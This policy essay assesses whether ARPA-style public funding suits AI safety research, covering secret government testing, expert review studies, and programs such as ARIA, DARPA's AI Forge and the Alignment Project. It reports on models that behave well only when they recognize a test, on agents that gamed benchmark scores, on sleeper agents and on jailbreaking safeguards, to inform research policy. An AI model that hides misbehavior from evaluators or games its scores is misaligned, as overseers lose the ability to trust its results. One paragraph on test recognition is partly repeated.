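But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the June executive order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for risky models and decide which ones meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. The public can't check the process either. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

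The Federation suggests that outside research centers with cleared staff check the evaluations. It means centers that contractors run for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, but nearly all of the Energy Department's laboratories have the same legal form. Los Alamos and Livermore could check each other's AI tests the way they check each other's work on warheads. This would catch some errors while keeping classified information secret.

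Most other AI safety research has little need for the same secrecy. Researchers studying why models deceive people, or how to see what a model is computing, make progress by publishing methods that others can test and criticize. Weapons laboratories often publish unclassified work, but their review procedures would slow this research unnecessarily. Laboratories that do mostly open science, such as Lawrence Berkeley, would suit it better.

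### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already tried having one agency both promote a dangerous technology and judge its safety. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the laboratories, was responsible for encouraging nuclear power and licensing reactors.

The conflict became public in the early 1970s in a dispute over emergency cooling. If a reactor lost its coolant, a backup system was supposed to flood the core before it melted. Small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that the water might not reach the core. At hearings that began in 1972, scientists from Oak Ridge and the Idaho laboratory testified that they doubted the commission's safety rules. The commission's reactor development division controlled the money for this research but was more interested in building a new type of reactor. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, had pressed for more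 attention to safety and lost his job in 1973.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its licensing role to a new, independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The laboratories went to a research agency that promoted nuclear technology and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The Genesis Mission puts the department in a similar position with AI. Its new office would lead AI research across the department and rely on partnerships with frontier developers. If the people testing OpenAI's models worked under that office, an unfavorable result would embarrass their managers and might upset a partner that other scientists in the same building depend on. The department doesn't license AI, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill wouldn't let it, so the comparison is imperfect. But the AEC's scientists had no licensing power either, and they were vulnerable because the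 people promoting reactors controlled their budgets.

Moving evaluation to Commerce would not remove the conflict, because Commerce exists to help American business and runs a program to export American AI. A separate commission would be closer to the 1974 reform, but none of the three leading bills would create one.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still pays the laboratories for research and technical advice, but it chooses the questions and makes the licensing decisions itself. An AI regulator could do the same, buying classified tests from Los Alamos or Livermore and deciding what to do about the results. The regulator would need its own budget for the tests. Under the 2024 memorandum each department pays its own costs, so the Department of Energy could end the testing by spending the money on something else.

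## Whether AI safety research suits ARPA-style funding

AI safety research meets some of the conditions for ARPA-style funding better than energy research does, and others much worse. Experiments are quick and cheap, and a developer can adopt a good idea within weeks. But experts often disagree about which projects are promising, and nobody has a measure of safety as useful as the price of electricity.

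### The conditions for ARPA-style funding

Azoulay and colleagues set three conditions for a field to suit the ARPA model, including a mission with numerical goals and smaller, trackable goals along the way. They doubt that a US effort to "revolutionize" understanding of the human brain would qualify, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain.

The technology also has to be at an early stage. Performance tends to follow an S-shaped curve as researchers put in more effort, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the easy gains run out. The ARPA model suits the start of the curve, where a technology exists but few people have explored it.

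Finally, ARPA-style funding suits a field only if something stops good ideas from reaching users on their own. In energy, the obstacles include the cost of building at full size and competition from established suppliers. Drug development has less need of an ARPA because startups can take a drug through early trials and then sell it to a larger firm.

Applied to energy, the argument for an ARPA rests on five premises:

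- Other funders neglect work of high social value.
- Experts can recognize promising projects.
- Funders can measure progress.
- A few years are enough to prove a concept.
- Someone will adopt the result.

Energy research satisfies the first four reasonably well and has had the most trouble with the fifth.

### What developers leave out

Frontier developers already pay for a lot of safety research, so a public funder has to find out what they neglect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues on economic grounds that developers do too little exploratory work. Such research costs money up front, and its results help competitors who paid nothing. Companies have been much keener to refine methods already central to their products.

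Safety research also needs computing power that a company could use for other things. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats safety research as competing for chips with paying customers and with capability research, which makes models more powerful. Anthropic has said that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, but developers don't routinely publish what share safety research gets.

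Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, reduce its regulatory burden or make its products more useful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* identified three areas with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

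- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem,
- multi-agent safety, which concerns AI systems that interact with each other, and
- safety by design, the area closest to ARIA's original plan for Safeguarded AI.

The forecast about model organisms did not hold for long. Anthropic's fellowship program for outside researchers now includes projects on model organisms, according to *TASTE*, a 2026 study by Baig, Joren and Benton of how well people and AI models judge safety proposals. A program director who spent 18 months preparing a program on the topic could have found that a developer was already supporting such work.

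Other gaps may last longer. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 72 percent were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 0.8 percent used evidence from deployed systems, and about 1 percent studied people. Developers may do more of this work privately, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that they have commercial reasons to avoid it, since the findings could hurt sales or attract regulators. Research on defenses may be neglected too. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards researchers more for new attacks than for defenses.

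Parts of AI safety are therefore neglected, but a funder can't rely on a two-year-old list of gaps. Program directors are themselves supposed to look for areas that others aren't funding, which is an advantage here as long as they check again before committing money.

### Whether experts can recognize a good project

For *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers considered each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

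Before the discussions, researchers comparing two proposals for the same question agreed on the better one 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but when a researcher reported strong confidence after a discussion, others agreed 68 percent of the time. Researchers reported strong confidence in only 65 of the 353 comparisons they made after discussion.

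Baig and colleagues tested AI models on pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained. Other researchers' scores matched the first researcher's ranking an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60 percent of the time, and most models did no better than chance. In a stricter comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, human agreement was 83 percent.

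The 77 percent figure applies only to pairs that the study selected for being easy to tell apart. To see what the percentages might mean, suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and each researcher independently identifies it with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53 percent implies that p is about 62 percent, and agreement of 77 percent implies about 87 percent. These figures could be too high, because researchers who share a mistaken belief will also agree with each other. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects were worth doing.

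This result weakens the case for having a panel of experts rank AI safety proposals, but the ARPA model was built for fields where reviewers disagree. A program director can fund several rival approaches and drop the ones that fail. The proposals in *TASTE* had also survived several rounds of filtering, which removed the obviously bad ones that researchers could have rejected in a real competition.

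The researchers also had only 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. In about a third of disagreements, someone misread a proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work. A program director who had spent months studying the field would make fewer of these mistakes.

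The rest would be harder to settle with more study. In 23 percent of disagreements, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize, and in 21 percent they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. An AI safety funder should therefore expect its program directors to disagree, and would probably do better with several than with one. It could also ask reviewers how confident they are, as the study did, which would take little effort.

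### What could replace cost per kilowatt-hour

SunShot's target could be measured consistently, was hard to game and was close to what customers wanted. The nearest equivalent in AI safety may be the cost of getting past a model's safeguards. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken.

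A funder could aim to raise this cost to, say, $1 million for every leading model, without making the models refuse more harmless requests. This would be a clear dollar target that independent testers could check. But unlike the cost of solar power, the cost of an attack can collapse overnight when somebody publishes a clever trick. A model may also withstand testing only because the attackers happened to miss a weakness. And the measure covers only misuse by people, not a model pursuing goals of its own.

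Researchers usually test for that second danger by putting a model in a situation where it could misbehave and watching what it does. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reports no confirmed sabotage. This is reassuring only to the extent that the models would have behaved the same way outside a test.

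Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, its measured rate of misbehavior is

0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 1%

Safety test scores can improve without models becoming safer. For example, a model might misbehave 10 percent of the time, but never when it recognizes that it is being tested. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, its measured rate of misbehavior is 1 percent. If its successor recognizes 99 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.1 percent, and the new model looks ten times safer although its behavior in real situations is unchanged. A funder that paid for lower scores might get models that are better at spotting tests. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this problem with OpenAI's evidence that GPT-6 Astra was its most aligned model. Solar researchers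 don't have this problem, because solar panels can't detect a test and change how they perform.

Even ordinary test scores depend on who reports them and how. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed an older model's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5 to 11.5 percent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and that it was considering changing the number back.

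Funders can probably best avoid these problems by measuring how well safety tools work instead of how safe models are. Researchers can train a hidden flaw into a model, then ask another team to find it. They can also plant attacks among harmless actions and count how many a monitor catches. The funder knows the right answer in both cases, so it can set milestones such as finding 80 percent of planted flaws. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but a tool that can't find them is unlikely to find anything subtler.

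### Three-year projects and two-month releases

At ARPA-E's pace, a technique that relies on the quirks of one model could be obsolete before its project had properly started. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released within about a year, nine of them from Anthropic. ARIA cancelled its largest award in Safeguarded AI because AI progress had overtaken the plan.

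However, a few years is a very long time in AI safety research. Testing how long a battery lasts takes months, but researchers can retrain a small model in under an hour. Anthropic designs its fellowship projects to take one or two researchers four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. The average ARPA-E award of $2.7 million would cover the computing for 45 such projects, though not the salaries.

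ARPA-style funding rests on the premise that a few years are enough to prove a concept, which is easily true of much AI safety research. ARPA-E's timetable is too slow for this research, but a funder could change it by making awards of six months to a year and deciding after each whether to continue. The funder would also have to design programs much faster than ARPA-E does, or choose problems that will still matter after several generations of models, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding something.

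Experiments may also get slower. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) warns that some failures may appear only after an AI has worked by itself for days, and that researchers might need many such runs to observe them reliably.

### When AI agents can do the research

The same study is also relevant to whether a funder should pay human teams at all. Chen and colleagues asked AI agents to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

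1. Four agents surveyed earlier research on a failure, then five others worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours.
2. Each of the five proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate system scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.
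5. The agents shared their scores and tried again.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on at least one of the failures each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. On all seven failures the researchers covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after about six hours on average.

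The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. But being able to make that many attempts is a real advantage, and a cheap one. Five agents running for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, plus the cost of the chips. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

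The agents also nearly matched a developer's own work. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix, so it does not measure alignment in general.

About 2.4 percent of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. The monitors caught these attempts and none became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents made little effort to hide them. Agents with a strong enough drive to score well might tamper with the test itself.

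Today, an AI safety funder should not pay a human team to spend three years lowering scores on existing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best methods. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) similarly proposes leaving AI any task measured by a number that is easy to check. People would decide which numbers are worth improving, work out what could go wrong, and interpret surprising results.

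This division of labor is awkward for the ARPA model. Program directors manage research through milestones, which best suit the kind of work that AI agents can do for a few dollars an hour. People are most useful on problems that nobody has learned to measure, which makes milestones hard to set.

However, much of an ARPA program director's job is turning a vague worry into a measurable problem. ARPA-E's staff did this when they turned a general wish for cheap energy storage into a cost target. An AI safety program could pay people to create a trustworthy test for a failure that has none, with a milestone that requires the test to catch flawed models its designers haven't seen. Once the test worked, AI agents could do most of the search for a fix, and the program would need more money for computing than for salaries.

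### A handful of customers

A researcher with a better way of training frontier models has only a handful of potential users, whereas the inventor of a new battery can approach hundreds of utilities and manufacturers. The researcher may also need help from those few users to do the research.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how quickly a developer can act on safety research. SecureBio, which works on preventing biological threats, received the model from OpenAI 22 days before its release, including a version without biological safeguards. It found that one early version, with an outer layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time. Few energy inventions reach a customer as quickly as this finding reached OpenAI. But SecureBio could do this work only because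 OpenAI gave it access, and it had to deliver its final report within 18 days.

Adopting a safety method also costs far less than building a factory, so AI safety research has less of a valley of death than energy, as long as a developer wants the result. But developers don't always want a method, even a proven one. FAR.AI built its proposed minimum standard for safeguards entirely from defenses that some developers already use, yet attacks costing less than $300 succeeded against two of the four models it tested. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes many Chinese companies as making little attempt at safety. While customers are competing for chips, developers will be especially reluctant to adopt a method that uses extra computing power for every answer.

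An ARPA-style agency can succeed with few customers. DARPA did well with one main customer, the military, and Azoulay and colleagues argue that the military's clear mission mattered more than its purchases. Unlike the military, which asks DARPA for help, AI developers never asked for an outside agency to direct safety research. Governments could strengthen demand by requiring independent tests, much as a carbon tax would create customers for clean energy. Evaluation tools already have government users, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

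Researchers can begin without permission by using models whose weights anyone can download, as Chen and colleagues mostly did. Their agents also succeeded with open models of up to 72 billion parameters. But to try the approach on a frontier model, they needed an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which only Anthropic could supply. A funder without access to frontier models would have to assume that its results apply to them.

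### Safety research that makes AI more capable

A better battery benefits nearly everyone except competing manufacturers. AI safety research can have a more serious side effect, because a method that makes AI more reliable may also make it more powerful. Gan points out that outsiders find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, and that safety research can advance capabilities. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by fixing safety's share of computing power in advance, unless safety work also speeds up capabilities.

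ARIA accepts this side effect openly. It plans to release Safeguarded AI's tools as open source so that frontier developers can use them to improve their models' formal reasoning. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win" because models that reason better would make the tools more useful. That may be right, but better formal reasoning could also help a model find flaws in other people's software. Research on scientific judgment has the same problem because a model that learned to pick good safety projects might also get better at picking capability projects.

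The ARPA model could make this worse, because ARPA-E counts private investment and sales as success. An AI safety program that judged itself by how many developers used its results would drift toward research that improves their products. Developers have the strongest reasons to pay for that research themselves, so the program's funding would make the least difference there.

Defenders can reply that a modest public program would hardly speed up capabilities, because developers already spend so much on them. They can add that developers ignore safety methods that make a model less useful. Both points are reasonable, and a flat ban on research with commercial uses would exclude too much. A program director could instead ask whether each project would improve safety more than it would speed up capabilities, and keep the riskiest results private. The answers would depend on the same kind of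 judgment that researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed about.

### Evaluation tools, formal methods and alignment theory

The five premises hold better for some kinds of AI safety research than for others. The ratings in the table are rough judgments based on the evidence above and on Safeguarded AI's record.

| Premise | Evaluation tools | Formal methods | Alignment theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others neglect it | partly | mostly | mostly |
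| Experts can pick projects | fairly well | fairly well | poorly |
| Funders can measure progress | yes, using planted flaws | yes, if the specification is right | rarely |
| A few years are enough | yes, often months | yes, for single components | unclear |
| Someone will adopt it | developers and governments | owners of critical software | nobody until it produces a method |

Evaluation tools fit the ARPA model best. A program director can set a numerical goal, teams can try many designs in a year, and governments want the results even when developers don't. The weakest premise is that evaluation is neglected, because developers and government institutes already fund a lot of it. A program would have to concentrate on what they don't cover, such as collecting evidence from deployed systems, and for that it would need companies to share data that might embarrass them.

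Progress in formal methods is easy to measure because a computer can check a proof. The field also has an ARPA-style success in DARPA's secure helicopter. Adoption is its weak point, because owners of old software have to replace some of it and frontier developers have little reason to put their models behind a mathematical gatekeeper.

Alignment theory includes questions such as how to get an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. There is no benchmark for this, and a theorist who has made no visible progress for two years may be failing or may be close to an answer. A program director with quarterly milestones would probably push theorists toward smaller problems they knew they could finish. Long grants to individual researchers, like those the Howard Hughes Medical Institute makes, would suit theorists better. The hands-off approach of ARPA's computing office in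 the 1960s might also suit them better.

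## Proposals for an ARPA for AI safety

Several think tanks have proposed new public bodies or offices for AI safety research, but the plans that include budgets use only parts of the ARPA model. DARPA and ARIA, which already use the model, have started related programs. A new agency would have to offer something these programs lack.

### What people have proposed

The most detailed plan is *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It describes "CAISI+", an enlarged version of the Commerce Department's AI testing center. CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, for a five-year total of $490 million to $1.05 billion.

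CAISI+ would test models for catastrophic risks and advise the president in emergencies. The Federation of American Scientists, which published a fuller text of the memo, says CAISI+ would also fund research on alignment, control and security. Like ARPA-E, it would have special hiring powers and could offer competitive pay. But a three-year research program would have to compete for attention with tests the White House wanted immediately. None of the bills that would give the Commerce Department more power over AI has become law.

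In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, the Institute for Progress, another think tank, asked for a $250 million pilot. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a hidden trigger makes it misbehave. A new office would send one group of experts to leading AI developers to look for such weaknesses, while another group worked on defenses. The institute wanted the pilot to grow into a multibillion-dollar program.

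This proposal would make a good ARPA program because planted triggers make progress easy to measure. But its price is high for a pilot, since the same money would fund about eight typical ARPA-E programs. The nearest federal effort so far is probably DARPA's AI Forge, which has a broader subject and much smaller awards.

The Federation of American Scientists also made a more modest request, urging the White House and the National Science Foundation to make AI assurance and security a research priority in the AI Action Plan, with a role for DARPA. The plan, released in July 2025, called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. This request came closest to succeeding, though it is hard to tell how much the Federation's advice contributed.

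The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes that the government compel the heads of AI companies to cooperate on a joint project under officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The project's first task would be to write national safety protocols, perhaps with tiers like those for biology laboratories. The proposal has little in common with ARPA, which pays people who want to take part. The government has not tried this approach.

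### DARPA's programs

DARPA was funding related work before the Action Plan. Its *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) invited proposals for a program that combines theory and experiments to guarantee how well AI will perform. Kitware, a software company, announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that it had won $3.7 million to build the program's testing framework.

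Another program, SABER, develops ways to find security weaknesses in AI that the military already uses. BAE Systems has a $3.9 million SABER contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). A third, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated reasoning so that people can verify the results (Military & Aerospace Electronics). All three programs aim to make AI reliable, which helps with safety but doesn't directly address a model that deceives its developers.

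DARPA has also paid for a small experiment with alignment researchers. *AICRAFT*, a call for applications from the company AE Studio, offered six researchers two weeks of work by professional engineers. Each researcher would spend about four hours on the project and receive $1,000, while the engineers did the rest. AE Studio would recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for another three months. This is a cheap way to test ideas that researchers have no time to pursue, though many of these ideas need more than two weeks.

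AI Forge, the program that followed the Action Plan, is much larger. DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation and chose its problems with help from eight frontier AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from the military and intelligence agencies. The program manager, Matthew Marge, described this process in a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

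DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that industry has neglected these problems because they lack immediate commercial uses, which is the usual argument for funding white space. Asking companies which problems they neglect is a little odd, though, because even if they know best, they may nominate work that they would like someone else to pay for. DARPA hopes the program will eventually persuade companies to invest in this research themselves.

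The program's selection process also departs from the ARPA model. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that runs the program's website, sets out the steps:

1. Each interested university submits one five-page abstract on one of the program's challenges.
2. A Governing Council invites the best teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
3. The council picks the winners, and a contractor called Riverside Research negotiates their agreements.
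4. The winners work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

A council therefore makes the choices that a DARPA program manager would normally make. Each university can also submit only one abstract, so the University of California, Berkeley, gets no more entries than a university with one relevant researcher. If several Berkeley groups have good ideas, someone at the university has to choose between them before DARPA sees any.

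Only US universities and military academies can lead projects. Companies can join as partners if Riverside Research approves, but national laboratories can't take part. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. These rules exclude much of the AI safety field, since many of its researchers work at companies and nonprofits or outside the United States.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its initial request for information. But in August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan, AI Forge still had no active projects.

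### ARIA and the Alignment Project

ARIA follows the ARPA model more closely. According to its *Applicant guidance*, each Programme Director directs the review, selection and funding of projects in a programme worth £10 million to £100 million. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme, led by the entrepreneur Alex Obadia, has nearly £50 million to help AI agents negotiate and work together securely. Delaney and colleagues found that AI companies were neglecting multi-agent safety, among other areas, so the programme plausibly fills a gap.

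Scaling Trust combines grants with prize competitions. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered between £100,000 and £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months. It planned to fund four to six teams to build open-source tools, plus three research centres and up to twelve other teams to do fundamental research. For the competitions, ARIA is building an "Arena" in which AI agents will run organizations in a small real economy, trading, making payments and operating machines. The strongest teams will share a prize pool of several million pounds. ARIA planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

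ARIA's new directors used to spend their first months defining a broad area of research before building programmes within it. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, announced in *Opportunity spaces* that the agency would set seven areas in advance so that new directors could start on programmes immediately. This should save time, which matters in a field that moves as fast as AI, but it also gives directors less freedom to find an area that nobody else at the agency had thought of.

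The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project chooses research more conventionally but manages it somewhat like an ARPA. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

More than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* had allowed one week between the deadline and the first decisions, so the institute's staff can't have planned to spend long on each application. They shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to improve its proposal with help from a research sponsor, and a panel independent of the sponsors judged the revised proposals. Sixty projects won an average of £450,000 each.

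Fewer than 8 percent of applicants won, compared with about 59 percent of those shortlisted, so most of the selection happened at the stage with the least information. After selection, the institute can provide an expert adviser, and it normally pays each month only after the team reports on its milestones.

The portfolio is broader than most program directors would choose. It includes economists at Yale and MIT who study incentives, physicists at Stanford who want to make AI training more predictable, and LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. That breadth suits alignment theory because nobody knows which approach will work.

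The project's future is less certain. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The institute later described a similar program that year as "unlikely" on its website for *The Alignment Project*, though it expects to make other academic grants.

### Six designs

The table gives a rough comparison of the main ways to organize a public effort.

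| Design | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agency | many problems over many years | slow to set up |
| Program in an existing agency | a problem close to the agency's mission | has to follow the agency's rules and priorities |
| Single large institute | research that needs shared equipment or close teamwork | hard to redirect or close |
| Focused research organizations | one technical goal that needs a full-time team | a wrong goal wastes years |
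| Prizes | results that judges can check | teams have to pay for the work first |
| Purchase commitments | products that the government will use | the buyer has to know exactly what it wants |

New agencies have had mixed success. Congress authorized ARPA-I, for infrastructure, in 2021. The Federation of American Scientists' *Why Listening Matters for Moonshot Programs* describes its organizers still touring the country to gather ideas in June 2024. ARPA-H, the health agency, did far better. Its *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026) requests $945 million for fiscal 2027, nearly three times what ARPA-E got for 2026.

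An independent agency would take longer to start than a program inside DARPA, though AI Forge shows that even DARPA can take a year. DARPA's programs also have to serve national security, so DARPA would find it hard to justify a study of how chatbots affect teenagers.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a single institute, an international AI Safety Project with exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) gives a rough idea of the cost. It proposed general AI laboratories at about $100 million a year each, plus operating costs, with about 50 permanent researchers, 50 visitors, 100 to 200 engineers and 100 other staff at each. Salaries at frontier AI developers have risen a great deal since then, so the same staff would probably cost much more now.

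RESI, a new nonprofit with cryptographers among its founders, is also building an institute. It aims to find precise definitions of safety and methods that provably meet them. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) prefers an endowed institute run by scholars and rejects program directors. Its plan would protect unpopular research, but an endowment paying out 4 percent annually would need $5 billion to provide $200 million a year.

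A focused research organization is a temporary nonprofit team that pursues one technical goal. ARIA's cancelled £18 million award would have created something similar. The Institute for Progress proposed a longer-lasting version called X-Labs, which would be independent institutions with flexible grants of $10–50 million a year. The National Science Foundation has since launched a program with that name, offering up to $50 million a year per team, according to Granted AI. The institute's proposal was about using AI for science, but a team building tools to read a model's internal computations could work the same way.

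Prizes and purchase commitments pay only for success. Suppose the government promises to spend $10 million a year for five years on any monitor that catches 90 percent of planted attacks with few false alarms. The government pays nothing unless somebody builds one, and then it gets a tool it can use, whereas a prize might reward a prototype that nobody maintains. But a startup would need investors to pay for the research, and they would have to trust the government to keep its promise. A developer could also tune its monitor to the kinds of attack in the test.

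### What $200 million a year would buy

ARPA-E has spent $4.21 billion on about 1,700 projects, or about $2.5 million each. At that price, $200 million a year would start 80 AI safety projects. Staff and overhead might take a tenth of the budget, leaving $180 million and 72 projects. If each project also needs c million dollars of computing, the number falls to

180 / (2.5 + c)

| Computing per project | What it might pay for | New projects a year |
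|---|---|---|
| none | mathematical theory | 72 |
| $0.5 million | about $15,000 a month for three years, the most Anthropic gives a fellowship project | 60 |
| $2.5 million | heavy use of AI agents throughout the project | 36 |
| $20 million | training large models from the start | 8 |

The cost of computing could therefore limit the agency to eight large projects instead of dozens of rival approaches. This estimate is slightly pessimistic, because ARPA-E's $2.5 million includes laboratory equipment that AI researchers don't need. Shorter projects would also let the agency fund more of them. AI Forge capped its first awards at $1.5 million for a year, with computing covered separately, and the agency could start 120 projects at that price.

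Some funders get computing power from companies. The Alignment Project launched with up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to DIGIT, or an average of up to about £83,000 for each of its 60 projects. Credits let a funder support more research with the same budget, but an agency that relies on them could lose them if it funds research that embarrasses the companies.

### The case against a new agency

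Good program directors would be hard to find, because candidates would have to understand frontier AI, give up a salary at an AI developer and turn down jobs at ARIA and DARPA. If each of the 72 projects started every year lasted three years, about 216 would be running at once. At roughly 20 projects per director, the agency would need only about 11 directors, but it would have to replace three or four of them every year.

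The quality of program managers matters more than their number. *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (Institute for Progress, 2022) reports that Arati Prabhakar, a former DARPA director, has argued that empowered program managers are a large part of why the model works. An agency that gave the same power to mediocre people could do worse than an ordinary grant panel. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This shows that some experts will work for a government, but not that they would be good at choosing which of other people's research to fund.

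A public agency might also duplicate what philanthropists and companies already fund. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in 2023, has more than $10 million (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* presumes that the project's original £15 million was less than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in a year.

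Supporters can reply that existing funders turn away most applicants. The Alignment Project rejected more than 740 applications, including 41 that it had already helped to improve. Those 41 are decent evidence that more money could fund worthwhile work, since staff had picked them from a large pool. The other rejections provide little evidence of this, because many of those proposals may have been weak.

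Politicians or companies could capture the agency. The Technology Policy Institute points out that the US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years. ARPA-E has survived hostile budget requests, largely because Congress protected it. Companies can influence research more quietly. OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and each funder may score applications by its own criteria. The project's independent panel provides some protection, and a public agency with its own budget would depend less on such donors.

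Military funding raises another objection. One commenter on *AICRAFT* argued that making AI reliable for armed forces helps them build more dangerous weapons. Others replied that the project was basic research and that the military would build AI with or without good alignment methods. That reply is reasonable for research that anyone can use, such as work under AI Forge, which requires permissive open-source licensing. But it would not persuade researchers who object to working for the military at all, and a civilian agency could recruit some of them.

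The most serious objection is that rules for developers matter more than research. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wants a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, with criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. ControlAI, an advocacy group, would turn the Commerce Department's center into an independent regulator. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests setting thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research and giving companies incentives to move resources toward safer work if AI crosses one. Any of these measures could affect far more computing power than a $200 million fund could buy.

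Gan's model partly supports this view. Slowing capability research helps more than giving safety researchers extra chips if safety knowledge grows mostly with time, but more research money does more good if that knowledge depends on unfunded experiments. The first condition probably holds for some problems and the second for others.

Khanna wants developers to prove before release that a model is contained. Supporters of research also argue that a regulator can't certify this without a reliable way to test it, and that if the tests are poor, a law could result in official approval of dangerous models. A regulator could fund better tests itself, as CAISI+ would, or leave that to a separate agency that has no deadline for approving the next model.
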